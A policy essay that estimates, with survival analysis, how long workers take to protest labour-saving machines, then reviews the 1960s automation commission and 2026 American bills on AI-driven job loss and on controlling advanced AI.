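S(t) = product of (n − d) / n over every moment up to t

Here S(t) is the estimated share of trades still quiet at time t, n is the number under observation just before the moment, and d is the number that act at that moment. A censored trade never lowers the curve, as *Kaplan-Meier Estimator* explains, but it leaves the group when its observation ends, so each later event lowers the curve more.

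The nine cases with a true announcement are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Months | Trade | What happened | n | Share still quiet, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Writers | Strike | 9 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| 6 | Hyundai workers | Strike | 8 | 0.89 × 7/8 = 0.78 |
| 8 | Times printers | Lockout | 7 | 0.78 × 6/7 = 0.67 |
| 13 | AI company researchers | Quiet so far | 6 | 0.67 |
| 18 | Office workers without a union | Quiet so far | 5 | 0.67 |
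| 26 | Yale clerical workers | March | 4 | 0.67 × 3/4 = 0.50 |
| 48 | Other union members | Quiet so far | 3 | 0.50 |
| 122 | Truck drivers | Quiet so far | 2 | 0.50 |
| About 246 | Croppers | Riots | 1 | 0.50 × 0/1 = 0 |

The median lag is 26 months, the first time at which S(t) is 0.5 or less. The five trades that took mass action have a median of eight months, so including the four open cases more than triples the estimate. Across all 20 cases, including the open ones raises the median from about three and a half years to about ten.

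The method corrects for trades that have not yet had a backlash, but not for trades missing from the list. Adding the American telephone operators as a tenth trade, censored after 86 years without a large strike against automatic exchanges, changes the steps to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, then 0.56 at 26 months and 0.28 at 246 months. This one trade raises the median from 26 months to more than 20 years, and there must be dozens more like it.

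The curve for the nine-trade table drops to zero at the end only because the trade with the longest wait rioted. Before that it levels off, which could mean that the remaining trades will never act. *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (2023) treats a long flat stretch with many censored cases as a sign that observation has gone on long enough. The flat stretch here has only two censored cases, so it is weak evidence of that.

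The method also assumes that trades that drop out of observation are as likely to act later as those that remain, which is doubtful here. After 122 months, the table's estimate for truck drivers is based entirely on the men who cut the nap off woolen cloth in 1812.

### What goes with a short lag

Workers who already had a union tended to respond sooner. In the ten cases with a legal union and a dated first response, that response came within two years and seven months. The weavers, croppers, knitters and farm laborers, who had no legal union, took between six and 44 years. But all four of those cases date from before 1831, when news traveled slowly, inventions took longer to become useful, and the law restricted unions. The only modern workers who responded without a union were the AI company researchers, who took nine months and are not typical.

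Unions do not seem to speed up mass action in the same way. Their members struck after five months in one case and 15 years in another, and the truck drivers have not struck. A union may be slower to strike if it has other ways to get what it wants, such as lobbying or negotiating a buyout.

A near deadline is the best predictor of a fast strike. The writers, the film actors, the Hyundai workers and the printers at The Times all had a contract date, wage talks or an ultimatum within about eight months of the start, and all four had a strike or lockout in five to eight months. They also settled quickly, in eight to 19 months. But neither the Pacific dockworkers nor the video game performers struck when their deadlines first came. At least three of the four fast disputes were also as much about pay as about machines, so those strikes may have been coming anyway.

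The truck drivers' case is the only one where pending bills set off the first response, which took eight months. The croppers also spent years pressing their case in Parliament, but long after the machines appeared. There was no large-scale violence or strike over the machines in either case while lawmakers were considering the matter, though the Wiltshire attacks of 1802 came just before the parliamentary inquiries. Two cases can't show that a pending bill prevents strikes or violence, but it seems plausible, and it matters for anyone trying to time an AI law.

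The Luddites and the Swing rioters all acted during downturns, but by then they had waited between ten and 44 years, so the downturns ended long lags rather than causing quick revolts. A downturn is also not enough by itself, because the Linotype printers did not strike against the machine even in the depression of the mid-1890s.

### How little 20 cases can establish

Nineteen of the 20 cases are British or American. The other, Hyundai, is from Asia and is less than a year old. The table has no cases from Germany, which has works councils.

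The cases are also less independent than they look. They involve only ten technologies, with seven rows on generative AI, three on containers and three on computer typesetting or tape. The film actors saw the writers strike first, and Luddite delegates traveled between districts, so a revolt in one trade made the next one more likely.

Even if the 15 completed mass actions were a random sample, they would give only a rough estimate of the median lag. The standard 95% interval for the median of 15 values runs from the fourth smallest to the fourth largest, here about eight months to 15 years. Of the nine trades with a true announcement, three had a strike or lockout within a year, and the 95% interval for that share is about 7% to 70%.

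The cases support only modest claims. A large strike can follow the news of a machine within half a year or take decades. Where there is a union, some organized response has usually come within about two and a half years. Lags may have become shorter over time, but we can't tell from these data until the cases that began in the 2020s have had as long to run as the older ones.

### What a proper dataset would need

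A better estimate would start from a list of machines or occupations and only then look for protests. The written notices of technological change required by the *Canada Labour Code* are one possible source, because they exist whether or not anyone objected, but they cover only unionized employers under federal law. For trades without unions, a researcher could sample occupations from an old census and search the trade press for the first mention of a machine that could do the work.

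Estimating p to within ten percentage points would take about 100 trades, if they were a random sample. Comparing conditions would take many more. Union, deadline, bill and downturn can each be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations, so 100 trades would leave about six in each. For every trade, including those with no backlash, the researcher would also need contract expiry dates, local unemployment and the date observation ended. Having two people code the cause of each strike separately would help, since how the causes were coded alone moved the median here from three and a half years to ten.

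Old newspapers could supply many of the dates, but finding them would take a lot of reading. To find unrest before 1830, Caprettini and Voth searched British newspapers for the words "machine attack" and got 15,986 articles. They read a random 35% of them, about 5,600, and found that in many the two words were unrelated. Together with a search for arson, this produced 69 attacks on machines over 71 years, and they warn that the true number may be higher.

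## From protest to law: when a window for governing AI opens

Dockworkers, printers and screenwriters settled with their own employers. Most office workers have no union, so binding terms on how AI takes over their work would have to come from a legislature. Legislatures don't have the fixed deadline that an expiring contract sets, so a bill can wait ten years for a vote and then pass within weeks.

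### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known explanation of this pattern in 1984. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarizes it as three "streams" that mostly run separately:

- Problems: officials come to see a situation as something they ought to fix, often after a disaster or a bad statistic.
- Policies: experts and advocates work out proposals, and the workable ones survive.
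- Politics: elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups make politicians more or less willing to act.

A new law has a good chance only when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and political will come together. Kingdon called this moment a policy window, and it is usually short. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution usually has to exist beforehand. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, lists Kingdon's reasons why: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or nobody can agree on a single proposal.

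Later scholars split the window into two stages, which can be years apart. In the first, a problem and a proposal get onto the agenda. In the second, politicians decide, and vetoes and party majorities matter most.

The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future, because once a law has passed, a historian can always find a window that allowed it. A disaster doesn't always open a window, since its effect depends partly on whether organized groups are ready to push for a law. The theory is still useful as a checklist, because a missing stream is a good reason to doubt that a law is coming.

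### The automation scare of the 1960s

Americans feared mass unemployment from machines long before AI. Prout (2023), in *Guaranteed Income? 14th Grade?*, traces the word "automation" to a Ford executive in 1946. That year, *Fortune* magazine predicted that the factory worker would soon be obsolete. In October 1955, Representative Wright Patman led nine days of hearings on automation, which Frazier (2025) recommends as a model for AI policy. The country was prosperous at the time, and Congress did not pass a federal retraining law until 1962.

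The recession of 1960–61 came next. Kennedy (1960), campaigning for president in Flint, Michigan, warned that automation "threatens millions of Americans with technological unemployment". In another campaign speech, archived by The American Presidency Project, he called the issue the "No.1 domestic problem" the next president would face. In February 1961, *Time* ran an article titled "The Automation Jobless". Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) gives the unemployment rates.

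| Date | Event | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| June 1959 | Before the recession | 5.0% |
| May 1961 | Kennedy asks Congress for a retraining program | 7.1% |
| August 1964 | Johnson signs the law creating an automation commission | 5.0% |
| February 1966 | The commission reports | 3.8% |

Kennedy asked for the retraining program in the same speech in which he proposed landing a man on the moon. All three streams had met: unemployment was high, a training proposal was ready, and the new president had campaigned on the issue. Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in 1962, less than two years after the Flint speech.

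The act was much narrower than the alarm over automation. In *MDTA and CETA*, Ginzberg (1996), who chaired the program's advisory committee, recalls that Labor Secretary Arthur Goldberg wanted to combine training with job creation, but the White House told him it would accept only a training measure. Training appealed to Republicans who blamed unemployment on workers' skills and did not want the government to stimulate the economy. Vice President Lyndon Johnson won over conservative southern senators by arguing that the act would help poor black southerners support themselves and promising not to publicize that goal. So a good part of the coalition did not care much about automation.

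The program soon moved away from automation too. Within a year, Labor Department researchers noticed that many applicants had very little schooling, and over time the money shifted from skilled workers displaced by machines to the poorest job seekers. On average, training lasted 22 weeks.

### A commission that reported too late

The first bills to set up an automation commission dated from July and November 1963, according to the Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). President Johnson signed *Public Law 88-444* (1964), which set up the commission, in August 1964. He appointed its members in December, including the auto workers' leader Walter Reuther and the economist Robert Solow. Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM joined later, but dissociated himself from every recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

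*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, concluded that technological change had sped up, but not enough to cause mass unemployment. Output per hour had grown by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. The report blamed the high unemployment of the 1950s on an economy that grew too slowly to absorb both this extra output and the new workers. It concluded that the number of people who stayed unemployed depended on total demand, although machines determined which people lost their jobs. Howard Bowen, the chairman, wrote in the introduction that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down" technology.

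They wanted the government to employ people who could not find work, guarantee every family a minimum income, and pay for 14 years of schooling. Press reports at the time put the minimum income at $3,000 a year per family and its annual cost at between $2 billion and $20 billion (New Zealand Press Association's *Guaranteed Incomes Plan In U.S*).

Little of this became law soon, and Prout writes that the proposals were "ultimately shelved". Johnson appointed another commission in 1968, which proposed a negative income tax, a payment to poor families that shrinks as they earn more. *Heineman Commission Proposal* attributes that commission partly to the administration's wish to delay action until after the 1968 election. Public jobs did better. President Nixon vetoed one bill that included them, then accepted about 200,000 in the slump of 1970–71, when soldiers were coming home from Vietnam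 and the jobs had almost nothing to do with automation.

Rubinger and Noonan (1980), in *Federal Industrial Innovation Policy*, reviewed this commission and several later ones on innovation. They concluded that governments kept studying the issues but rarely acted on them, partly because the studies took place far from where officials made economic decisions. Their review focused more on research and industry than on income guarantees, but their criticism applies here too.

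Timing was probably a bigger obstacle. Unemployment had peaked almost five years before the commission reported, and by February 1966 the worry was inflation. The outcome was partly a success, since the people who feared for their jobs in 1961 mostly wanted jobs, and the economy supplied them. But anyone who hoped to use the scare to win an income floor needed the proposal in 1961.

The order of events also matters for AI. Congress passed the law before the careful study was done, so it acted on a diagnosis that its own commission later rejected.

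### AI and work in 33 parliaments

AI has entered politics faster than automation did. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual search for words about AI and automation narrowed these to 19,411. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then classified each speech in its original language, without being given the speaker's party, and identified 5,317 that connected AI with work. It also recorded whether the speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what response the speaker wanted.

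The lead researcher coded 538 of the speeches by hand for whether they concerned AI and work, and agreed with the model on 97.8% of them. A second person checked 190 cases chosen for their difficulty and agreed on 85.8%. The model is therefore good enough to estimate roughly what share of speeches concern AI and work, but less reliable on borderline speeches.

AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. Over the same period, the part of that AI debate that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all speeches about AI and work:

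2023: 1.06% × 18.0% ≈ 0.19%
2026: 1.70% × 33.8% ≈ 0.57%

The subject tripled in about three years and still took up only about one speech in 175.

| What speakers wanted | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Investment in AI and help with adopting it | 55.2% |
| Regulation or restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as income support or shorter hours | 2.3% |

Chueri and Törnberg found politicians arguing over whether to speed up AI or put conditions on it before job losses had forced the issue. Most earlier research on automation had assumed that politicians would wait for people to lose their jobs and then argue over compensation. Most speakers wanted more AI. Among the calls for restriction, 36.1% concerned copyright and the protection of creative and media work, and only 27.2% concerned safeguards against job loss, or about 6% of everything speakers asked for. The share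 for compensation is slightly too low because the researchers counted robot taxes as restriction.

About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view of AI called it a threat to work, while 80% to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties called it an opportunity. The radical right's position is surprising, since European voters more exposed to robots have moved toward those parties. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often. Governing parties were more enthusiastic about AI than opposition parties, even after accounting for ideology, so the politicians keenest to restrict AI tend to be out of government.

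The study covers speeches rather than laws, and only in countries with usable records. Its data end in April 2026, before most of the American bills on AI and jobs, so compensation may well have a larger share by now.

### Bills about jobs

In May 2026, Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reported that no American bill dealt with job losses on the scale AI executives predicted, but within three months at least one did.

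- Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on August 7 to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI (Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026)). It would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and spend the money on building homes and infrastructure and on child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
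- Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, from September, would make the companies that gain most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers (Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026)). The Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed it, as Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) shows.
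- Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October that would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if joblessness jumped (CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026)).

Casar's plan had been ready for a while. In May, the American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), an op-ed reprinted on Casar's website, argued that unemployment could match Great Depression levels and that taxing AI could pay for a jobs program. Kingdon would advise preparing this way, since a finished bill is ready to use when a crisis comes.

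Another advantage of Wyden's bill is that its longest benefits would start automatically. The trigger is an unemployment rate of 8.5%, according to Blake (2026) in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill*. If Congress passed the bill now, it wouldn't need to find a majority during a crisis. But 8.5% is a high bar, and unemployment peaked well below it during the automation scare of 1961.

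A more modest proposal came in July, when two senators from different parties asked for better data on AI's effects on work (Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026)). Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the size of the losses does not justify delay. The history of the 1960s gives some support to both positions. Better data would have kept Congress from misdiagnosing the problem, but the window had closed by the time the data arrived.

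AI companies have also made proposals of their own. According to Free Systems, Anthropic published ideas in October 2025 that included taxes on computing power and a program to help displaced workers, and in spring 2026 OpenAI proposed a 32-hour week at full pay and a public wealth fund. The proposals are not binding. Free Systems doubts such offers can settle the matter, because the workers who would have to accept the bargain have not yet organized to negotiate it. It suggests that companies instead commit now to share their profits if measured unemployment passes a set level.

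### Bills about losing control

Fewer proposals address the other fear, that people could lose control of AI systems. The most sweeping is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. It would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). The AI company employees who wrote to the government in July made a milder request for help building the means to slow down.

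Companies have also taken voluntary steps. Anthropic, for example, agreed to an outside assessment by METR, but it might not have been able to redact as much under a legal duty to disclose.

The Trump administration's AI framework of March 2026 asked Congress to override state AI rules and speed up permits for data centers (Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026)). It also asked Congress to ban unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. Hollywood's actors had won similar protection in their 2023 contract, so Congress had a tested rule to copy. Labor scholars told Bloomberg Government that protections usually spread into law this way, after unions win them firm by firm. Only about one American worker in ten has a union to negotiate such terms.

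None of the bills described here had become law by early December 2026. Democrats take over the House in January, which will help some of them get hearings and perhaps votes, but the president can still veto anything that passes.

### Does anger about jobs help safety rules?

It probably helps them get onto the agenda. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff that compared attention to AI on social media with attention in Congress. Lawmakers followed public discussion of AI's economic effects, but not of its ethics. Loss of control is not quite the same subject as ethics, and Schiff's data predate the layoffs of 2026. Still, senators may pay more attention to letters about jobs than to letters about a distant danger.

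Some of the same politicians are pushing both to protect jobs and to restrict AI. Casar sponsors both the jobs bill and the superintelligence ban. Sanders has warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, and he has also proposed a moratorium on new data centers, which would slow AI whatever the motive. A single bill can also address both jobs and safety, as the 2026 House transportation bill did by combining a safety standard for driverless trucks with grants for drivers.

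Jobs legislation might crowd out rules on controlling AI, because congressional committees have limited time and a jobs bill is easier to explain than a rule about training runs. If Congress passed a trust fund and longer unemployment benefits, many voters would reasonably think it had dealt with AI. In Kingdon's terms, the window would close because the problem seemed fixed, even though Congress had done nothing about control.

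A token tax could make this worse. Once the tax funds child care, any slowdown in AI would cut that funding, so the families and workers who depend on it would have a reason to oppose a slowdown. Casar's bill might therefore weaken support for his ban, although a small tax would matter less than a large one.

Party politics could also get in the way. The named sponsors of the main jobs bills are Democrats. Free Systems notes that support for regulating AI is bipartisan when pollsters ask about it in general, but that a partisan gap appears when they ask about specifics. Safety rules bundled with a new tax could lose Republicans who might have voted for the rules separately.

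The 1960s are the closest precedent, and they suggest that job fears on their own lead to help for workers but not to limits on the technology. The training act did not restrict any machine, and neither Kennedy's proposals in Flint nor the commission's main recommendations would have done so. But nobody in 1961 had a bill ready to restrict computers. On balance, worry about jobs seems to help people who want safety rules, provided they finish a short bill of their own before unemployment rises. Otherwise, someone else's bill is likely to pass instead.

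### When would the window open?

Free Systems guesses that a real backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. It chose two points because each extra point of unemployment has tended to reduce the vote share of the president's party by about one point, so a two-point rise would have changed the result in 2024. Free Systems admits that the threshold is speculative. In the spring of 2026, almost no voters named AI as their most important issue.

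The automation scare meets both conditions. Unemployment rose by 2.1 points between June 1959 and May 1961, and a national magazine blamed machines. Kennedy won the White House during that period, and the result was a fairly mild, bipartisan law. Free Systems expects an angrier backlash this time, because people would be losing jobs while the economy boomed and AI companies got rich. That could be right, but there is no modern American example of such job losses on the scale that AI executives describe.

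Unrest could also come earlier, from expectation alone. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes forecasts in which AI gradually takes over while society goes along without resisting. He argues that people act on what they think is coming, so the approach of advanced AI might itself cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity". The cases of skilled workers support him only in part. The Teamsters did lobby against a forecast, and Hyundai's union objected to robots that had not arrived, but people seldom took to the streets over a machine that nobody had yet used unless an election or a contract gave them an occasion.

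### What a lag costs

Waiting for a window costs more when the technology is changing quickly. The number of times a capability doubles during a lag is

doublings = length of the lag / doubling time

OpenAI's account of its own research implies that the work done by its AI agents, relative to human work, doubled about every two months between May and mid-August 2026. In May the agents did less than one day of work for each day of human work, and by mid-August they did 3.1, which is at least 1.6 doublings in at most three and a half months. This measures how much work the agents did, and some of the growth came from staff using them more, so this pace cannot continue for long. The table therefore also shows a doubling time of one year.

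| Lag | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 doublings, 64 times | 1 doubling, 2 times |
| 3 years | 18 doublings, about 260,000 times | 3 doublings, 8 times |
| 5 years | 30 doublings, about 1 billion times | 5 doublings, 32 times |

The larger numbers in the middle column are absurd as forecasts and show only that nobody can plan five years ahead on the 2026 trend. The slow column is more useful, because even there, after a five-year lag, lawmakers would face something 32 times as large as what the first protesters complained about. Five years would be longer than usual, since the cases that ended in a contract or law took a median of just under two years. But a few of those took five years or more, and seven of the 20 cases have not ended in either.

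Training has the same problem. A 22-week course like those of the 1960s would last about two and a half doublings at OpenAI's pace, so the job might change a good deal before the course ended.

Laws that name a particular product will become outdated under either assumption. A duty to notify workers, or a payment that starts at a set unemployment rate, should last longer. An automatic trigger is harder to design for loss of control over AI, because the clearest evidence of the problem might be an accident. A safety law would have to use a trigger that can be measured beforehand, such as the share of a company's AI research done by its own models.

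### Does backlash ever work?

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that protest against automation usually doesn't lead to law. In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe, asked the Doge of Venice to act against the printing press, which was ruining scribes and, he thought, corrupting girls with Ovid. The Doge ignored him. The Luddites also failed, which Transformer attributes to their small numbers. There were never more than a few thousand active Luddites in a country with as many as a million textile workers, and almost everyone else stood to gain from cheaper cloth. Similarly, AI that does legal work hurts law students but helps anyone who needs a will.

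This is a strong argument about banning a technology, but a much weaker one about the terms on which it is introduced. New York's printers got jobs for life, and East Coast dockworkers have kept their ban on fully automated terminals. Almost every backlash has failed to stop the technology for good, but most workers in these cases were asking for less than that.

Transformer also gives the best reply, which is that AI threatens a different class of people. Lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers are a far larger share of the population than they once were, and have much more influence over politics and the press than the Luddite weavers, who could not vote. Free Systems adds that job losses also change the votes of people who keep their jobs, because they see what happens to neighbors and relatives.

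Professionals have some weaknesses too. Few belong to a union, especially in finance and technology, and they disagree with one another. Law firm partners, for example, can profit from software that replaces their junior lawyers. Many professionals also use AI every day and like it. Free Systems reports that five states account for about half of the use of Anthropic's Claude but only 38% of working-age Americans. If job losses follow the same pattern, the angriest voters will be concentrated in a few places, which would help them in the House but hardly at all in the Senate, where every state has two seats.

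State licensing laws already limit who may do the work of doctors and lawyers, a protection the weavers lacked. Old laws also protected Yorkshire's croppers until Parliament repealed them. Doctors and lawyers look better placed to defend their laws, and their influence will probably show first in a fight over licensing. Licensing would protect current license holders better than graduates looking for a first job.

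### Laws against the protesters

Protest can also open a policy window for the protesters' opponents. In early 1812, Parliament saw the riots, rather than the machines, as the problem. The government had a bill ready to make frame-breaking a capital crime, and large majorities supported it. It passed in five weeks, while the knitters' own bill to regulate their trade failed that summer.

An American version would more likely override state laws than punish protesters. President Trump's framework already calls for such a law, and AI companies would have good reason to support it, since they want to avoid 50 sets of rules. Depending on its wording, it could cancel protections that workers have won at the state level, including California's rule on disclosing AI layoffs. Violence would make harsher laws easier to pass. If someone burned down a data center, Congress would probably pass a law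 to protect data centers well before it passed a jobs program.
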